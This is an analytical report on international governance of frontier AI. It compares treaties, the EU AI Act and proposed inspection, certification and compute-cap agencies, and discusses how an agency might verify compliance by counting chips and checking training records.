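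*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails". Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should have confidence that AI serves good purposes and stays "out of the hands of bad actors". The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

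Independent checks would strengthen the hypothetical promise most, because an expert with access could confirm that a developer had tested its model. The announcement does not specify who would appoint the experts, whether a developer could refuse them or what would happen after a bad report. It also proposes no new organisation. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of the British institute, and the institute could do some of the work.

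The G20 has a major advantage over the Paris group because the United States, China and the EU all belong to it. But it works by consensus, has no permanent secretariat and issues declarations that create no legal duties. An agreement there would therefore be a pledge, unless its members later negotiated a treaty elsewhere. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

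Britain has also chosen to seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids writing domestic rules that might soon clash with international ones. But British negotiators will be asking other governments to accept principles that Parliament has not yet made legally binding on developers in Britain, and if the talks fail, Britain will have neither an international agreement nor a dedicated law.

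### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a Strasbourg-based human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first treaty to place legal duties on states for their use and supervision of AI. Governments negotiated the text in about two years, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

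The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to have measures that protect human rights and democratic processes throughout the life of an AI system. Each party must provide for transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, and give people a way to complain if an AI system has violated their rights. Article 16 requires measures to find and reduce the risks of AI. These must require testing before first use and after a significant change, but only "where appropriate". Each party must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or ban.

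The duties are binding, but loose enough that one party could comply by requiring months of outside testing and another by accepting a short statement from the developer.

The convention exempts national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exemption may be the most serious for frontier AI. If a developer trained a very capable model and kept it for its own researchers, a government could argue that the convention did not apply.

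The convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also "address risks and impacts" from other companies, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change that choice at any time.

Declarations in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, cover how the treaty will apply to private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them. Ukraine has chosen other measures, which it does not specify. The EU will apply the convention through its AI Act, so the treaty should change little for a developer that already complies with EU law.

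The convention is a binding treaty, but governments mostly report on their own compliance. Each party reports on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. A conference of the parties exchanges information, makes recommendations and can help settle disputes amicably. It can discuss a poor report, but the convention gives it no inspectors and no right to obtain a company's test results.

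The convention had 21 signatories by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). They include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel, but not China. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, and the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records that Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October.

The Council of Europe's convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three by member states. After ratifications by the EU, which is not a member state, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, which is, it needed three more, including at least two from member states. Once it has them, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027. It would not bind the United States, which has signed but not ratified it.

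### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it.

The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. They must also evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find.

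The Commission can enforce these duties. It can demand documents, including the results of any tests a company promised to run before releasing a model. It can also examine the model through technical access and require the company to restrict it or take it off the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

EU lawmakers have introduced the Act in stages, and in 2026 they agreed to postpone some of them.

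| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties and fine developers |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Most rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules on high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts |

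The postponement gives employers, banks and manufacturers more time to comply, but it does not suspend the duties of frontier developers. The Commission has had the power to enforce those duties for only four months, so it is too early to judge how it will use that power.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements, whereas a company that declined to sign in Seoul or Paris took on no duty.

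The Act's exclusions are much like the convention's. It does not cover systems solely for military, defence or national security purposes, or models still in research and not yet on the market.

### Autonomous weapons: thirteen years before drafting

States have been discussing one kind of AI, autonomous weapons, for much longer. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. In 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, agreed to discuss them. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a formal group of experts followed in 2017. In 2019, the parties endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles.

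On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

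The parties to this convention decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that nearly all the others support. The General Assembly can move faster because it votes. In December 2024 it passed a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and called for further talks in New York.

If talks on frontier AI followed the same schedule as those on autonomous weapons, starting from the Bletchley summit, governments would begin drafting in November 2036. This is probably too pessimistic. Autonomous weapons are a hard case because the states with the most advanced armed forces would have to restrict themselves in a field they consider vital to their defence. The same convention produced a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995 under the same consensus rule, after a much shorter negotiation and before any army depended on them. This suggests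 consensus is slow mainly when an important state already has something to lose. That is a bad sign for AI, because the United States and China both treat leadership in it as a national interest.

The weapons experts' two years will end in late 2028. If training compute kept growing at the pace Epoch AI estimates, the largest training runs would use roughly 25 times as much compute by then as they do now.

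## Proposed agencies: inspection, certification and joint research

Researchers and AI companies have proposed international bodies with powers that governments have so far not granted. An early example is Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith's 2018 proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new institutions. Most of those that would give an international body real influence over developers follow one of four designs.

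| Design | Mandate | Members | What it controls | Main powers | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Keep the most capable AI projects safe | Often left open | Projects above a threshold | Inspect, audit, limit release | Usually none named; loss of chip imports in one version |
| Certification body | Check that states regulate AI properly | States, perhaps starting with a small group | National regulators | Audit and certify states | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
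| Joint laboratory with a monopoly | Develop advanced AI safely | Any state that accepts the ban on rivals | Large training runs anywhere else | Sole right to train above the limit | National penalties for companies; chip export controls against states |
| Treaty to halt development | Prevent superintelligence | All states, led by the United States and China | Training, chips and research | Approve or forbid training, track chips | Economic sanctions, sabotage, military force |

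Suppose a company in a member state plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of Grok 4's. That is 500 times the threshold of 10^24 operations suggested in three of the proposals. What happens to the company depends a great deal on the agency's design.

### An inspection agency on the nuclear model

In May 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They proposed that any project above a threshold of capability or computing power be subject to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they released a model, and set security requirements. Smaller projects, including open-source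 ones, would need no licence or audit. The founders also wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

The company in the example would have to admit inspectors and pay for audits, and the agency might later limit the release of its model. It is unclear whether the agency could forbid the training itself, because the founders' list of powers does not mention it but ends in "etc." They separately suggested that developers might agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year, in which case the company might have to wait. OpenAI did not specify a numerical threshold, a list of members, a voting rule or a penalty for refusing inspection. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law.

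Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, imagined an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in a 2021 book chapter, *New Institutions*. The agency would coordinate national regulators and enforce global "red lines". Like the IAEA, it would promote peaceful uses and contain dangerous ones.

The latest version is milder. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, describe an agency that would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build up their regulators, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not "license every model", which leaves open whether it would license a few. (Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, served with Chesterman on the UN's advisory body, which did not recommend an agency in 2024.)

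Chesterman and Hall would start with a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies. They name Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and Singapore among the states that could build momentum, and say the United States and China should not be able to block the process at the outset. If the company in the example were French, the agency could help French officials evaluate its model, but France would decide whether the run went ahead. The agency would not affect an American company until the United States joined.

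Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge gives states a stronger reason to join. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, links four institutions:

1. National regulators assess the risks of large training runs and approve them in advance.
2. An International AI Agency harmonises the national rules and monitors how states apply them.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), bars exports of advanced chips to any state whose regulation the agency has not certified.
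4. The United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs together, in a public-private partnership.

The company would apply to its national regulator. If its government approved the run without a proper assessment, the agency could withdraw the country's certificate. The country could then no longer import the chips it needs for the next run, which is a much more concrete threat than a critical report.

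The threat of losing certification works best on countries that depend on foreign chips and still have access to them. The United States controls much of the supply, and since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Belfield has called those controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" (quoted in Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). China has already lost legal access to many of the best chips, so it has less to fear from losing its certificate. The United States could offer to restore access if China joined, but China would then have to accept supervision of its developers while an American-led partnership trained the most advanced models.

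Some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the two technologies are too different. Their objection is stronger against an agency that copies the IAEA's methods than against one that borrows only the idea of an inspectorate with a threshold.

*Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2026) proposes controlling access to models instead of their training. The European Union would lead the organisation, and states, industry, researchers and civil society would have equal representation. The organisation would license the application programming interfaces (APIs) that let other companies' software use a frontier model, and might give licensed APIs their own internet domain. A developer could finish training a model without a licence but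 would need one to sell API access. The system would be hard to apply to a developer that kept its model for its own staff or published it for anyone to download.

### Certifying national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states instead of dealing with companies. The design draws on civil aviation, where ICAO audits how governments oversee their airlines and other governments can keep out airlines from countries that fall short. It also draws on shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well states combat money laundering and publishes "grey" and "black" lists of those that do badly.

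The IAIO would work with national regulators to write minimum standards. In one version, each state would have to license frontier models above a threshold such as 10^24 operations, companies that use more than a certain amount of computing power for training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips. The IAIO would then check whether each state had passed the necessary laws and could enforce them.

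The company in the example would send its national regulator a description of the training procedure, data and hardware before training began. The company or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. No data centre could lawfully rent the company the chips until the regulator approved the project. The regulator could give that approval without any international official needing to see the company's plans.

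If a country's regulator gave licences to anyone who asked, the IAIO could penalise the country by refusing to certify it. Certified states would then stop importing goods whose supply chains included AI from that country, and could refuse to sell it chips.

Governments are often reluctant to impose such penalties because each prefers that others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state that kept buying from an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default and governments would have to act together to avoid it. The researchers also cite a finding that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

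The mechanism could fail if a very large market left. If the United States lost its certificate or withdrew, the remaining members would have to give up American AI and everything made with it, or change the rule. Most would probably change the rule. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a key state's exit could set off a cascade that weakened or ended the agreement. Enforcement would also be difficult, because software is easier to conceal than cargo and a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car which AI model helped design it.

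The design appeals to countries with frontier developers mainly because it protects the developers' secrets. The staff of an international inspectorate might learn how a company trains its models and take that knowledge home. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets. Under certification, the details stay with the national regulator. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, and a company like Microsoft would presumably prefer this arrangement too.

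Relying on national regulators to monitor companies also makes the certificate less convincing. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspections to those of a lift company and said a sign stating that the owner had done the inspection might carry less credibility. A national regulator is separate from the companies it monitors, but it may badly want them to succeed. States could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies directly, but Trager and colleagues intend this mainly for countries that cannot afford their own regulator. It would therefore be least useful in countries with many AI companies to monitor.

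The IAIO's board might reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology, alongside seats for other states, technical experts and civil society. Trager and colleagues are unsure whether the IAIO should belong to the UN, because the permanent members of the Security Council have more conflicting interests in AI than in aviation. Their proposal excludes military and intelligence systems, which they expect to take longer to control. Their timetable called for governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Governments have held four summits since and have not begun to negotiate that structure.

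### A joint laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pools its members' money to build machines that few of them could afford alone. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want states to pool chips and researchers in the same way. Such a laboratory could study safety without having to sell a product, but it would not regulate anyone, so the company in the example could continue its run.

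*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that member states set up a joint laboratory, MAGIC, and prohibit training runs above a set limit everywhere else. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 operations. Cloud companies would have to refuse larger jobs. Members would also restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

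Under this proposal, the company could not train its model. Its government would have to forbid the training run, and its cloud provider would have to withhold the computing power. MAGIC might one day train a similar model, but only after long preparatory work. It would start with systems about as capable as those of 2023 and try to build versions that it could prove safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly expand them. If it failed, it would stop and wait for new evidence.

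Any state could join the ban and share the benefits, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to be scientific and medical discoveries at first. Far fewer people would see the research itself. Staff would work in separate groups on computers cut off from the internet, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and face prison for disclosing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues give Singapore as an example of a suitable location because it has good relations with both the United States and China. *Taking control* (2023) includes the same consortium in a wider set of policies and presents it as a way to bring dangerous research under democratic oversight, though this secrecy would probably limit how much the public could oversee.

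The comparison with CERN also makes the proposal look more feasible than it is. Nobody else has a machine like CERN's largest collider because such machines cost so much and earn nothing, not because CERN has a legal monopoly on particle physics. Frontier AI companies already have the equipment, staff and paying customers, so governments would have to close part of a profitable industry to give MAGIC its monopoly.

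Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups. They would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, though this would somewhat weaken security and control. They also acknowledge that the computing limit would have to fall as developers learned to do more with less computing power. They do not discuss whether governments would agree to the plan. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* advises the UN against a CERN-like organisation because the UN has more experience with technical standards and ethics than with running laboratories.

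### A treaty to cap or halt development

A treaty could impose the limit without creating a laboratory to work above it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft, which takes some of its principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers believe that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these limits:

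| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

A technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. People could keep using existing models, even though many were trained with more than 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, was trained with about four times that many.

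The treaty would also control chips and research. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips would need about two years at full speed to reach the cap. The treaty would ban research on more capable general-purpose AI and on methods that would make the treaty harder to police. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that pace, in less than six years a developer could reproduce the model in the example without exceeding the cap.

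Any state could join the agreement, but an Executive Council would govern it. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, though it could add others later. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions, and the council could act only by consensus. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might accept the rules without formally joining, much as it now admits IAEA inspectors although it is not a party to the NPT.

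The company's run would be illegal from the start, and its government would have to prevent it. If another member suspected a violation, the accused government would have five days to explain. The council could then order an inspection. If it found a breach, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members could also take these actions against countries that had never joined.

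This procedure should work reasonably well against a company in, say, Brazil. If the company is American or Chinese, its government can block an inspection or a finding against itself, because the council decides by consensus. The other power could still act alone, since the draft allows any member with credible evidence to take necessary and proportionate action, which the council reviews afterwards. The members also promise not to treat such an action as aggression, and a great deal would depend on that promise between two nuclear-armed states.

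Checking compliance would be difficult as well: Ansari finds that the hardware tools most useful for verifying a treaty are also the least developed.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They also list its drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, the end of the American lead and the exposure of sensitive information to inspectors. They therefore suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency. The full restrictions could last for decades. Governments might lift them once researchers had spent years solving problems of AI control and there was an established consensus that their methods worked.

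The case for the treaty depends mostly on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty, and they think the risk is higher. Someone who put the chance at one in 10,000 might still want inspections and licences, but would struggle to justify military strikes on data centres.

### OpenAI's newer proposals

OpenAI returned to the subject in February 2026, when Altman called for an international organisation similar to the IAEA at the New Delhi summit. Kalak (2026), in *Sam Altman called for the creation of an “IAEA for artificial intelligence”*, reports that the organisation would coordinate risk assessment and transparency. Altman also warned that centralising AI in one company or country could be disastrous.

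In May, OpenAI supported a US-led global body that would include China. Citing Bloomberg, The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) says the body would probably develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. In July, Altman argued in the Financial Times for a "simple framework" for advanced AI. Chesterman and Hall describe the framework as a US-led forum of governments, technical experts and others, and criticise Altman for leaving out the UN the week before its Global Dialogue opened.

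The 2026 proposals are weaker than the one from 2023. The authority proposed in 2023 could have inspected a company's systems and restricted the release of its model, but neither power appears in accounts of the 2026 proposals. Under these, the company in the example could go ahead with its training run, perhaps using a benchmark from the new body to test the result.

The newer plan is more realistic in one respect, because it names the two countries that matter most. It also gives one of them the leading role. This does not quite contradict what Altman said in Delhi, since running a forum is very different from owning the technology. But the leader of a standards body can influence which risks it measures first, and Chinese officials would surely notice that.

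### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The strongest recent request from governments came on 21 September 2026, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Norway's prime minister and Finland's president and prime minister head the list of signatories. They ask companies to adopt safety protocols, including "mandatory" testing before release and independent evaluation with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their third point, addressed to all UN member states, concerns a new institution.

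The signatories want UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that is "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Because the text says only "explore", governments could study the idea for two years, decide against it and still comply. They could also justify expanding the UN's Panel and Dialogue instead, because the text refers to existing mechanisms.

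"Set standards" is the most familiar task on the list. The text leaves open whether the standards would be binding.

"Enable verification" is more cautious wording than "verify". An institution could enable verification by publishing test methods, training evaluators or approving laboratories, while national authorities did the checking. It could also send its own inspectors, if states later read the phrase that way. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a body that would "verify compliance", a stronger power than the signatories requested.

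The Call proposes to "convene states" when a model passes a capability threshold, a level of ability that states have agreed on beforehand. This is its most original part, since no UN body is responsible for watching for the triggers that the UN's advisers named in 2024. Somebody would still have to define the thresholds and judge, with the developer's cooperation, when an unreleased model had passed one.

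The signatories do not ask for an institution that could license, inspect, halt or punish. The company in the example could complete its run, because the run's size would not trigger anything. If the finished model passed a threshold, governments would meet to discuss it. The meeting would be useful if they had agreed in advance on what to do, but otherwise they would be starting a negotiation after the model existed.

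Twenty-two people signed at the launch, representing 20 countries (21 by Stanciuc's count) and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and foreign ministers from Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The list remained open, and 32 states had signed by the Bridgetown summit two months later.

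The group is unusually varied, and one member, Kenya, also helped found WAICO. But Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent from the launch. Without the two leading powers, the United States and China, the proposed institution could write standards and hold meetings, but mostly about models built outside its member countries.

The signatories have some influence of their own. The European Commission can already restrict models sold in the EU, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines are essential for making the most advanced chips. Together they could try something like the certification design by making access to their markets depend on independent testing, though the Call does not propose this.

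Several of them soon accepted weaker wording. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway also signed November's Paris Declaration, which refers more vaguely to a "cooperation mechanism". France, Japan and Britain signed it too, so the language may have been softened to attract more countries.

### One central body or several?

A government could support one of these designs and still doubt that a single organisation should be in charge. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines this question using the history of trade, environmental and other treaties. Supporters of a central body expect it to have more authority, cost less to take part in, and stop states from shopping around for lenient rules. Opponents expect it to be slow, easy to capture, and dangerous if it fails or becomes too powerful.

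The World Trade Organization is the supporters' best example of a central body with authority. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with its rules. Without a central body, treaties can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer partly by encouraging substitute chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and states took almost three decades to agree on a correction. But Cihon and colleagues point out that the United States backed the World Trade Organization, and that such bodies may simply express the power of the states behind them. If so, a central AI agency would have authority only once the leading AI powers gave it some.

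Fewer meetings would help poorer countries and civil society groups, which cannot send experts to Geneva, Paris, Shanghai and New York. They would also keep several secretariats from competing for the same few specialists.

The worry about speed is well founded. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on a large tariff cut in eight months, while a later round with 125 parties took 91 months. Cihon and colleagues add that such talks are slow when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments, and both are true of AI.

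These figures are a stronger argument against large memberships than against central bodies. An agency could start small, as Chesterman and Hall suggest, or let its staff make urgent decisions. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the training limit for security reasons, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it. WAICO took only a year to go from proposal to signature, though its members had agreed to very little.

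A powerful central body faces an especially sharp trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that an American president could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later left anyway. Separate agreements might let a reluctant state accept some rules and refuse others. For AI, the United States could sign an agreement on incident reporting long before one on inspections.

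A single agency could be easier for companies to capture than several, because lobbyists would have only one target. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic, but they also argue that when there are many bodies, only rich states and companies can afford to be present at all of them. Bayer treats capture as a leading risk and relies on institutional checks, transparency and oversight by civil society. The problem is probably worse in AI than in most fields under either arrangement, because so much of the expertise is inside companies. A single agency would at least be easier for journalists and small states to watch.

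Richer states used forum shopping to move talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and finally into the world trade system, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners against landmines used it too, leaving a deadlocked forum and winning a ban in a new one. AI companies can already choose among accords, as Google and Meta did by signing the White House accord but not the Paris Declaration. A central agency would stop forum shopping only if states could not leave it, or would lose something by leaving, such as the chip imports in Belfield's plan.

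Perhaps the most serious warning comes from Cihon and colleagues, who think a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it would block better attempts and discredit the whole idea. Several independent bodies are unlikely to fail at once. Stan Karanasios, an information systems professor at the University of Queensland, takes the opposite view. Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026) quotes Karanasios's argument that "an imperfect instrument is better than merely trusting AI firms".

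The need for a central body may depend on the function. Duplication is useful for evidence, testing and incident reports, because if three institutes test a model and one makes a mistake, the other two may catch it. It is much less useful for limits on training, because a company refused by nine authorities can still train its model if a tenth accepts it. The case for a central body, or at least a single shared rule, is therefore much stronger for licensing than for research.

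Licensing also raises the strongest fears of concentrated power. The MIRI draft would give two governments control over large-scale computing everywhere, and states would keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty a private company will probably build superintelligence, and that between one and ten people might then control the most powerful technology in history. They would limit abuse through shared control, narrow powers and transparency. This is a good reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its owners could control it. For anyone who doubts either point, the alternative to the treaty's surveillance is an ordinary industry with a few very large companies, which is much less frightening.

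The same defence does not apply to MAGIC, because it would try to build the technology itself. If it succeeded, a small and secretive staff would have the power that Scher and colleagues fear private actors could gain, although its member states would have agreed to share the benefits. Certification spreads power most widely, because each country keeps its own regulator, but it also requires the most trust in what other governments do at home.

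The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that the world would end up with a "regime complex", several overlapping institutions with none in charge. So far that has happened. Cihon and colleagues had proposed judging such an arrangement by whether its institutions contradicted each other, cooperated and filled the gaps between them. The institutions have multiplied since 2020 and often cooperate, but none inspects or licenses frontier developers.

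## Verification: could an agency check compliance?

An inspectorate, a certification body and a treaty to cap training would all need a way to check whether developers were following the rules. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its methods would work quite well for counting AI chips and finding large data centres, but much less well for finding out what the chips are computing, which most of the proposed rules concern.

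### How nuclear safeguards work

The agency's safeguards follow a yearly cycle of gathering information, planning, inspecting and drawing conclusions, according to IAEA's *Safeguards explained*. For a factory that makes reactor fuel, the cycle would go roughly like this:

1. The government declares what nuclear material the country has, how much, where it is and what it is for, as IAEA's *Safeguards Basics* explains. It also submits the factory's design, and inspectors compare the building with the drawings.
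2. The factory keeps accounts. Its opening stock, plus deliveries, minus shipments, should equal the stock now on site. Inspectors count fuel rods and containers, take their own measurements and compare the results with the books, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. A gap may be a measuring error or missing uranium.
3. Inspectors seal containers and leave cameras running, so that they need not recount everything on the next visit. Georgia Tech calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". It ends when somebody breaks the seals or removes the cameras.
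4. Inspectors return, sometimes unannounced. The timing depends on how fast the country could turn the material into a bomb. IAEA training slides give a goal of one month for material that is ready for weapons use, three months if it is still inside used fuel, and a year for material that needs much more processing.
5. Analysts compare the inspectors' findings with satellite images, trade data and published research.
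6. The agency draws a conclusion about each country. If there is a problem, the director general reports to the Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states and can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. A 2026 report on Iran, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), went to both.

In 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out nearly 3,000 checks in the field, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). A few years earlier, it had a core group of about 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 sites, according to IAEA figures.

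An AI inspectorate would not have to be much larger. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts (MW) worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Hiring would be harder because the private sector pays much more. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

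In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, the IAEA checks only selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An "IAEA for AI" would have to do its most important work in the United States and China, neither of which has ever given the IAEA full access.

The United States and the Soviet Union's inspections of each other may be a closer precedent. For thirteen years, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that states in two-party treaties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors about ten times as often as two-party treaties did.

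### What would correspond to each step for AI

| Nuclear safeguards | Equivalent for AI | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring material and sites | Declaring data centres, chips and planned training runs | Well, once a law requires it |
| Counting and measuring material | Counting chips by serial number | Well, but a count does not show what the chips do |
| Seals and cameras | Cameras in server halls, meters on power and network lines, counters inside chips | Cameras and meters exist; secure counters do not |
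| Visits and samples | Visits, and re-running parts of a training run from the developer's records | Visits would work now; re-running needs development |
| Satellite images, trade data, press reports | The same, plus electricity records | Well for large sites |
| Laboratory analysis | Tests of the finished model | Poorly |

Chips are easier to account for than uranium in some ways. Chips can be counted individually, whereas uranium powder sticks to pipes and filters, so a factory's records never exactly match its stock. Chips also come from very few places, so an agency could start counting them as they leave the factory. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

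An agency would learn much less from counting chips than from measuring uranium stocks. Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, so an undeclared stock is alarming in itself. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and an inspector who sees them running cannot tell which.

Training records could help an agency check compliance. During a long run, developers regularly save copies of the model's internal numbers, and they can log which data the model processed between copies. An inspector could pick two consecutive copies at random, repeat the training from the first, and check whether the result matches the second. The developer would have to either hand over valuable secrets or let the inspector run the test on computers that both sides trust.

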